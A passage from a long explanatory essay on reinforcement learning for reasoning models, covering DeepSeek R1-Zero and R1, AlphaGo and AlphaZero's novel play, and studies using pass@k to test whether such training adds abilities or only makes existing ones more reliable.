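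In the January version, DeepSeek wrote that the longer thinking was "not the result of external adjustments", but according to the revised version, it raised the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, close to the point where "wait" became frequent. The average length had been growing long before that, so the change cannot explain the whole trend, but it may well have contributed to the late surge. Counting words is also only a rough way to count checks, since a model can write "wait" and then repeat the same mistake. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise warns that measuring how such abilities emerge "requires a nuanced approach".

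Chains of thought don't have to keep getting longer. The team behind Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model from the same month, found that long answers were more accurate but expensive. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, the team added a second round of reinforcement learning to encourage shorter ones.

### What the base model already had

DeepSeek's January paper says that reflection and the exploration of alternatives "arise spontaneously", and that the model learned to reason "without any supervised data". That is accurate for the reinforcement learning, but misleading if it suggests that the behaviours came from nothing, because GRPO, like STaR, can only reinforce what the model already writes.

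DeepSeek itself later supplied the main evidence against the stronger reading. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* states that the base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". This enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then identify and strengthen the good ones. The word counts fit this account, since a five- to sevenfold increase means that the reflective words were there from the start, although the list also included everyday words such as "but" and "however".

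DeepSeek also discloses in the supplement that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says that it did not add them on purpose, but the base model may have learned from them indirectly. R1-Zero is unlikely to have picked up its habits from o1, because the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, o1-preview came out in September, and OpenAI hid its chain of thought. Any OpenAI answers in the text would have come from earlier models, which might have taught the base model to set out a solution in steps but not to spend thousands of tokens reconsidering it.

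Another experiment shows how much depends on the base model. DeepSeek applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1's help, without reinforcement learning, the model scored 72.6 per cent. The smaller model could evidently reason much better than it had learned to through its own practice. DeepSeek concludes that the reasoning patterns a larger base model discovers are crucial. The result also complicates any contrast between imitation and reinforcement, because the smaller model improved more by imitating another model than through reinforcement learning.

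The base model probably already had the component skills, and training taught it to use them much more often and for much longer. People also recheck their work. Published solutions seldom show this because writers delete their false starts, but it is common on the scrap paper of people who do mathematics. So R1-Zero's style differed from that of most solutions on the web but still resembled the way people think. Word counts and single-attempt accuracy cannot show whether it could solve problems that the base model would not have solved in any practical number of attempts.

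### Mixed languages and the price of readable reasoning

R1-Zero's chains of thought were often hard to read. The model could switch between languages within a single answer, and it did not format its work for a reader. DeepSeek suggests that it mixed languages because its base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text. Checking only the final answer did not discourage this.

For R1, DeepSeek therefore introduced a reward for consistent language, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. If the target is English and 150 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.75. DeepSeek added this to the reward for a correct answer.

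A group of four attempts shows how the two rewards interact. Suppose one is right and entirely in English, for a total reward of 2. Another is right but half in Chinese, for 1.5. The other two are wrong but entirely in English, for 1 each. GRPO gives the first a score of +1.51, the mixed one +0.30 and the wrong ones −0.90. Training still reinforces the mixed attempt, but much less than the other right one. Now suppose all four are right and only one is mixed. The three English attempts score +0.58 and the mixed one −1.73, so training pushes down a correct solution purely because of its language. If the model reasons slightly better in a mixture of languages, this will reduce its accuracy somewhat.

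DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, with and without it. Language consistency steadily deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered accuracy in programming. DeepSeek accepted this loss to get text that people could read.

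This loss is weak evidence that the model was developing a better language than ours. The loss was small, appeared in only one of the two subjects, and came from a single experiment on a small model. Any additional reward can also divert training from accuracy. And somebody who knows both Chinese and English can read a text that mixes them, so mixing the two is far from producing a chain of thought that no person can follow.

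Not everyone who tried R1-Zero ran into the problem. ARC Prize found "little to no evidence of incoherence" when the model worked on its puzzles, and concluded that human examples are not needed for readable reasoning in areas where answers are easy to check. It also suggested that this training can lead the model to develop its own specialised internal language. Its observations support the first claim much better than the second, since it reported no passages in such a language.

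DeepSeek's other remedy, which it called the cold start, was to give R1 readable examples before its reinforcement learning began. R1-Zero attempted thousands of problems several times each, and DeepSeek kept the attempts with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote many more attempts using these as examples, translating the reasoning into the language of the question where necessary, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on this collection before applying GRPO with the language reward.

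Later DeepSeek had the resulting model produce new solutions and, as in STaR, kept only correct ones. For readability, it also discarded chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 solutions. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 reached 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, slightly above R1-Zero's revised score. The readable examples clearly did not prevent a high score, but they may still have lowered it, since so much else changed between the two models. Nature Asia reports that R1 still mixed languages occasionally.

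The "I" and the thoughtful pauses in R1's reasoning are partly the annotators' work. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I" because DeepSeek thought users would find this more engaging. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style mainly reflects its own design choices and could lead people to trust the model too much. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team also toned down its human-like descriptions of the model in response to peer review.

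DeepSeek writes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning "may possess potential that extends beyond the limitations of current human priors", but gives no example. DeepSeek discarded the attempts that were hard to read before people and an ordinary language model rewrote the rest in plain prose. Any reasoning foreign to humans would have been among the first discarded, so the fact that the rest could be rewritten is little evidence against the idea.

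## What AlphaGo and AlphaZero found that people had not

People who argue that reinforcement learning can go beyond human thought usually cite board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained it in roughly the order that developers now use for reasoning models, first on human examples and then by trial and reward. But AlphaGo had advantages that a language model lacks, which limits the comparison.

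### From human games to self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. A game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10^360 lines of play (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). No computer can examine them all, so AlphaGo used neural networks to decide which lines to examine and how good they were.

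One network, the policy, learned to predict about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. On its own, it won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that rarely beat the best amateurs. DeepMind then had the policy play against earlier versions of itself, and made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This algorithm, REINFORCE, follows the gradient derived for STaR, with the result of the game as the reward. After more than a million games, the improved policy beat Pachi 85 per cent of the time.

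The improved policy played another 30 million games against itself, and a second network learned from these to estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with tree search, which explored possible continuations from the current position. The imitation policy suggested moves, and the second network scored the resulting positions. A faster, cruder policy also played some of the continuations out to the end as a further check. Tree search was already standard in Go programs, and Dean stresses that the networks alone did not reach superhuman play. Those networks included the policy improved by trial and reward, the part of AlphaGo that most resembles the training of a reasoning model.

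In October 2015 an early version of AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and its style alarmed few people. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* describes its familiar openings, standard defensive shapes and some cautious moves that are inefficient by the standards of today's programs.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games and began with random play. AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from the rules alone. In both programs, the network learned to predict the moves that the search had settled on. A good move that the network had rated as unlikely could therefore become one of its first choices, and the next search would start from there. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that AlphaZero mastered chess in a matter of hours and found interesting new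 strategies, although people had been analysing the game with strong programs for years. (Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind.)

### Move 37

On move 37 of its second game against Lee, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Professionals would have considered this nearly a wasted move, according to *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Quartz's *It’s not a human move*, written during the match, reports that some observers thought it must be a glitch. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Hassabis recalls that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

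Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Players of all levels have studied the move since. In a reflection published by Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui calls it a moment of inspiration that went against all conventional teaching and says no experienced human player would ever have played it.

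The 1 in 10,000 figure comes from the imitation policy and estimates how often strong players on a Go server would choose the move. A low probability is not remarkable, because most legal moves are bad and people seldom play them. If 200 of the 250 legal moves each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person would play one of those 200 in 2 per cent of turns. Move 37 stood out because it was both unlikely and good. Lee also played such a move two games later. His move 78 in the fourth game led to his only win, and it had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, according to Google's account of the match. The estimate therefore can't support Fan Hui's "ever".

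How AlphaGo chose Move 37 matters more for language models. According to 机器之心's summary of an MIT Technology Review essay by Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, the policy alone would have passed over the move. AlphaGo played it because a search through thousands of branches found that it led to a better outcome. Graepel argued that people misremember the move as a flash of machine intuition. Sampling from the imitation policy would take about 7,000 draws for an even chance of seeing Move 37 once. A search can reach it much more easily because there are at most a few hundred legal moves to consider at that turn. The hard part is recognising which of them is good, and for that AlphaGo relied partly on a network trained on its own games.

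### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Move 37 was one move in one position. It is harder to tell whether such programs have general ideas that people lack, and whether people could learn them.

Much of what AlphaZero learned was already known to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read off from the network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". But accuracy may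 fall simply because the last layers have to pick a move and no longer need to represent such concepts separately.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the part that people do not share. They published the full study as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Each position that AlphaZero examines produces a long list of numbers inside its network, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, v, and that the weighted sum of the activations is higher where the concept is present. They did not start from named chess ideas. Instead they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and a worse line that it had rejected, and looked for weights satisfying

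v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line. Suppose there were only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. Putting a weight of 1 on the middle number and 0 on the others gives 5 against 3, which satisfies the condition. They kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, so that most would be zero and each concept would be simple. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

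To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, one slightly stronger, chose different moves. This produced many candidate ideas, which they narrowed down with two screenings.

To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. They chose a version that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept, then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For concepts that passed, this short training brought the student to a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach through self-play. The student learned much less from random positions from AlphaZero's games. The test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

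To test whether a concept was new, the researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from the activations produced by AlphaZero's games and another from those produced by grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the AlphaZero patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the grandmaster patterns did, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first screening. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first screening and 17 or 18 would pass both.

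Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without a name or explanation for the idea. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

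| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the puzzles gives an idea of what they were learning. White has a bishop to develop, and the grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and it retreats to e3, but the pawn move has left Black's king slightly exposed. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count trades nine points for six. White stands better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but is lost if it isn't. Provoking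 a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster was surprised to see them combined for a long-term advantage in a position like this, and called a similar plan in another puzzle useful but "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from none out of four to two out of four.

Some of the best players alive had missed these plans, but they were able to learn the ideas behind them. After seeing a handful of examples, the same players found more such plans.

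The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. No comparison group took both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. Some puzzles may have been easier than others, and the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves, though Schut and colleagues think this less likely with players who look for hidden ideas for a living. The statistics also look weaker than reported. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a stated standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain seven times the error. But eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula, so the gain is less than three times the error. The result is still some evidence of learning, but not overwhelming evidence.

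Schut and colleagues only gave the grandmasters concepts that another network had learned quickly, so the study can't show whether AlphaZero has others that nobody could learn. The 97.6 per cent of candidates that failed aren't evidence that it does, because a candidate could fail for being useless or for fitting only a single position. The novelty test is also limited, because it compares AlphaZero's games with a sample of grandmasters' games, and a plan could be missing from the sample without being new to chess.

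If people can't match something in AlphaZero's play, it is more likely to be the amount of calculation than any single idea. The grandmasters saw lines that the search had already worked out. Finding such lines from scratch, move after move, is a different task from recognising the idea in them.

### How far the comparison with language models holds

Learning from human examples first does not in itself prevent a program from finding what people had not, since AlphaGo also started that way. Despite its name, R1-Zero is closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero, because its base model learned from human text before reinforcement learning began. R1-Zero and AlphaGo differ more in their reinforcement learning than in this starting point.

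A Go program is rewarded for winning, which is its goal, whereas a language model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and get the same reward. Self-play also provides endless practice at the right level. When a program plays a copy of itself, each side wins about half the games, so there are always wins to reinforce and losses to discourage. The opponent also improves as the program does. Developers of reasoning models, by contrast, have to keep finding problems of suitable difficulty.

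Graepel considers search the decisive advantage. He argues that a chain of thought is only more next-token prediction before the answer, and that a language model has no separate search like AlphaGo's to override its initial predictions. As 机器之心 reports, he also complains that the model keeps no explicit record of its hypotheses and its confidence in them, that its knowledge and reasoning are mixed together in the same parameters, and that it often makes up its explanations afterwards. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that all three complaints apply to people, and asked whether he himself could reason by that standard. Graepel answered that people reason badly unaided, better with pencil and paper, and really well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud said that, in that case, giving a language model similar tools should be enough.

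Graepel has a stake in the argument because he has started a laboratory in London. *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of its founders says the arguments models produce "basically can't be trusted". Graepel's account of AlphaGo is still convincing. A search can try a move that the policy would almost never sample, while the training used for STaR and R1-Zero can only reinforce what the model happened to write. But searching over text is much harder than searching over Go moves, as DeepSeek found. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already 10 billion possible two-token continuations.

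A language model may not need AlphaGo's kind of search to find something new. A model that tries an approach, sees that it fails and goes back is doing a loose form of search in writing, although it has to judge its own progress. General-purpose reasoning models have also produced new constructions in mathematics, which is evidence against the view that they can only extend human intuition. Graepel's argument is a reason to expect such discoveries to be harder without a separate search, but it does not show that they are impossible.

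He also points out that a Go player sees the entire board and knows the rules, while outside games people act on partial information and can't be sure what their actions will do. Hidden information alone no longer seems to be much of an obstacle. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. Earlier projects had spent millions of dollars on the game without matching the best humans. This one cost a few thousand dollars, and its program played far better than they did. But Stratego still has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play against itself as many times as needed.

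Formal mathematics comes closest to these conditions, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, writes such proofs by combining language models with AlphaZero's methods, and Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. Other kinds of originality are much further from meeting the conditions. Hassabis thinks that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than a new strategy for playing it. A program could check that a new game's rules were consistent and play it millions of times, but people would still have to decide whether it was worth playing, so training would face the same difficulty as with jokes about pelicans.

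## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

DeepSeek's scores for R1-Zero on AIME 2024 are mostly for a single attempt at each problem, so the base model may already have been able to solve most of the same problems, but only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this possibility on a range of smaller models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by allowing many more attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the base models solved about as many problems as the models trained with reinforcement learning, and often more.

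### Scoring many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A tester could measure it by drawing k attempts at each problem and checking whether any is right, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Yue and colleagues use a steadier estimate. The model makes n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and c of them are right. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

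where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. If 2 of 10 attempts are right and k is 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them include no right one. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

The estimate is steady only when n is well above k. If they are equal, the formula gives 1 when any attempt was right and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k they plotted, so the last point on each curve comes from a single batch of attempts per problem. On AIME, which has 30 problems, one lucky success can raise the score by 3.3 points.

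The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose model X solves half the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while model Y solves each problem in 5 per cent of its attempts.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 8 | 50% | 34% |
| 14 | 50% | 51% |
| 64 | 50% | 96% |

X is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but Y can solve almost everything if somebody can recognise the right attempt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the crossing of real curves in the same way. Training pushes the success rate on some problems towards 100 per cent while the rate falls on others, so the trained model resembles X and its base model resembles Y.

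### Better accuracy, no wider coverage

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested two models known for high AIME scores (Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B), two programming models and one that reads diagrams. The programming and diagram models had started from models that developers had already fine-tuned, so Yue and colleagues compared them with those fine-tuned models. The largest k was usually 128, 256 or 1,024.

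The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they started from overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained models Oat-Zero and DAPO led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but still fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

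Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. These are the percentages it solved:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
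| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the model could solve slightly fewer of them with 256 attempts than before. On new problems, the later training steps raised accuracy by 3 points but lowered coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, by more than 4.

The loss of coverage is less regular than the lack of a gain. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent, against 69.1 for the base model. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six finished slightly above it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on five more models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by an average of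 −0.5 points, which is close to nothing. (Adding a few solutions from a stronger model and a planned order of problems raised it by 9.8.)

Averages could hide new successes among the losses, so comparing results on individual problems is useful. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, a trained model solved 20, compared with 23 for its predecessor, and only one of the 20 was a problem the predecessor had not solved.

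Yue and colleagues go further and say that all the reasoning paths of the trained model already exist in the base model. Their evidence for this is weaker. They had the trained model write 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems, and measured how well the base model predicted the text. The measure, perplexity, is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | everything before it) )

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the base model predicted every token with certainty. The trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as those of the solutions that the base model was most inclined to write itself.

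But an average over a long text can hide one improbable step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.20 apart from one essential token, to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token raises the perplexity only to about 1.21, so the solution would look ordinary by this measure even though the base model would almost never write it. The repeated attempts are much better evidence because they show what the base model does produce.

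Distillation, by contrast, raised coverage. The version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's chains of thought stayed well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. So a model of that size could learn to solve more problems from a stronger model's solutions. This fits DeepSeek's finding that a 32-billion-parameter model gained more from R1's solutions than from its own practice. *The Invisible Leash* (discussed earlier with STaR) reports a similar contrast when both kinds of training used the same problems. On Minerva, reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on worked solutions, 41 per cent against 36, but with 256 attempts the fine-tuned model solved 67 per cent of the problems and the reinforced one 55.

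### Right answers by luck

The most common objection is that a model given enough attempts will get the right answer by chance. Each AIME problem has a thousand possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses include the right one with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64 per cent. Random guessing would therefore "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems on average.

A base model spreads its answers more widely than a trained one. *The Invisible Leash* measures this spread over 32 attempts. On AIME 2024, the final answers from the base model behind DAPO-32B were about as spread out as if it had chosen evenly among 11 answers. After training, the figure was about 3. The base model therefore has more chances to be right by luck, and pass@k counts a lucky answer as a success.

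Yue and colleagues reply that the curves also cross on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for 5 of 6, excluding a case too terse to judge, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6.

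It can be hard to judge whether a solution's reasoning is sound. One of the base model's solutions presented as correct is for a problem about what 900 residents of a town own. The formula and the answer, 73, are both right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Because the two mistakes cancel, one reader might call this good reasoning with careless arithmetic, and another might call it luck.

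*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called CoT-pass@k, where CoT stands for chain of thought. It has the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as right only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. There were far too many attempts for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter language model judged each chain several times, and the researchers read some of the cases that changed the result.

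They compared DAPO-32B with its base model. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger for AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on the easier MATH500 and AMC23 sets because the base model could already solve most of the problems with sound reasoning. It brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO-32B was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

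This is good evidence that guessing inflates the base model's AIME scores. It is less decisive about whether training let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, because the judge's mistakes also accumulate over many attempts. Suppose a model gets the right answer through bad reasoning in 5 per cent of attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 2 per cent of those. One attempt in a thousand then passes by mistake, and over 1,024 attempts the chance of at least one such pass is again 64 per cent. A judge that rejects sound but untidy working would instead understate what the base model can do.

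Wen and colleagues prove for GRPO what Chang and colleagues had proved for a simplified STaR, that rewarding only answers still favours sound reasoning as long as sound chains lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do. But the proof assumes that the model already writes some sound chains, and shows that they become more common. It therefore describes sharpening, though of the reasoning as well as the answer. In practice, even this sharpening was incomplete. On training problems that a model trained with DAPO had come to answer correctly nearly every time, typically only about 70 per cent of its right answers had sound reasoning behind them. When every answer to a problem received a reward of 1, training could no longer correct the unsound reasoning behind the rest.

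Results from programming conflict, even though it should settle the matter because tests are hard to pass by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an NVIDIA model, stayed ahead of the distilled model it started from on most versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench, up to 1,024 attempts. *The Invisible Leash* compares the same two models at 2,048 attempts, where the distilled model is marginally ahead, with 64.1 per cent against 63.4 on one version and 62.8 against 62.5 on another. AceReason's lead may disappear between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, or the two teams' settings may differ.

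### Longer training on more kinds of problem

The training run in the table above lasted 450 steps and used only mathematics. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers of ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning; Liu and colleagues, 2025) suspected that such runs stop before the model has really begun to explore.

The report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained the ProRL model. NVIDIA started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and trained it on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 processor-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 processors.

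Long runs tend to stall because the model's attempts at a problem become increasingly alike, which leaves GRPO little to compare. NVIDIA raised the upper limit in GRPO's clip function from 1.2 to 1.4, so that each update could raise an unlikely token's probability more. Like DeepSeek, it kept a penalty for moving away from a reference model and periodically updated the reference, in NVIDIA's case whenever progress stopped or reversed. Over eight successive runs, single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

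*The Invisible Leash* tests the finished model with far more attempts than Yue and colleagues used. Its results on puzzles go in every direction:

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest k | Starting model at that k | ProRL at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
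| Transforming a row of digits | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the first three, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Boxnet is the clearest case, because the gap had not narrowed after 16,384 attempts. In the graph puzzle the starting model was catching up, but training still raised the success rate from one in hundreds or thousands of attempts to 88 per cent.

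Part of these gains may come from learning the answer format. ProRL had practised on puzzles from this collection, while the starting model often wrote answers in a form the verifier rejected. For this comparison, the testers gave clearer instructions and accepted more formats, and ProRL kept its advantage on the three puzzles. They still list better formatting as a possible explanation, along with better coordination of steps the model could already do one at a time.

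The losses are also hard to interpret. A question about how two people are related has few possible answers, so reaching 100 per cent in 1,024 attempts may take little skill. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93 per cent of problems in 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83 per cent, but random guessing would find nearly every answer in that many attempts.

On the standard benchmarks, which exclude these puzzles, both models solved 2,400 of 3,404 questions and neither solved 805. The starting model alone solved 163, and ProRL alone solved 36. The rates of loss and gain are closer than these counts suggest, because the starting model had many more successes to lose than failures to fix. ProRL lost 6.4 per cent of the questions that the starting model could solve and gained 4.3 per cent of those that it could not. Some of these losses and gains are due to chance, since running the same model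 twice would also produce a few.

Long and varied training therefore seems to bring some problems within reach, mostly puzzles of kinds the model had practised, but it does not reliably widen coverage elsewhere. This roughly fits the view of Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University. They accept that RLVR mostly sharpens existing abilities when the practice problems are narrow and the chains of thought short, but they expect more when a model is better at checking answers than at finding them. Training can then reward the model for trying, checking and revising many times in one chain. Such a chain may solve problems that the base model's shorter attempts do not, even though the base model could perform each part.

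### The theory of the leash

*The Invisible Leash* also has a mathematical argument about what reward alone can do. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and does so perfectly. If the reference model writes text y with probability q(y), the best possible result is

π(y) = w · q(y) / Z if y is right, and q(y) / Z if y is wrong

where w is greater than 1 and grows as the penalty gets weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every right solution gets the same multiplier. If one method accounted for a millionth of the right solutions before training, it still accounts for a millionth afterwards, however elegant it is.

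If right solutions had a total probability of c before training, they have a probability of w·c / (1 − c + w·c) after it, where w is the factor by which training multiplies the odds of a right solution. With w = 1,000, a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts becomes one that it solves about half the time. A problem that it solves once in a billion attempts becomes one that it solves about once in a million, which is still too rare to be practical.

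This ideal update can never make a problem harder, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. The losses that Yue and colleagues found must therefore come from ways real training differs from the ideal. Real training samples only a few attempts per problem and uses one set of parameters for all problems, so an update that helps with many problems can make the model lose a rare success on another. Wang and colleagues call this capability erosion, and it may be possible to reduce it. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly, although the base model still had higher coverage at large k.

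Developers can also loosen the limit by replacing the reference model with the trained one, as DeepSeek and NVIDIA did. The multiplier then applies again. Under the formula, three rounds at w = 1,000 would raise a success rate from one in a billion to one in two. In practice, training would never sample a solution that rare. But the formula also leaves out whatever the model learns from easier problems, as does the two-method example for STaR.

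### Is one success in a thousand an ability?

Yue and colleagues count a model as able to solve a problem if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Their critics find it odd to say that a model "can" solve a problem when it fails 999 times in a thousand.

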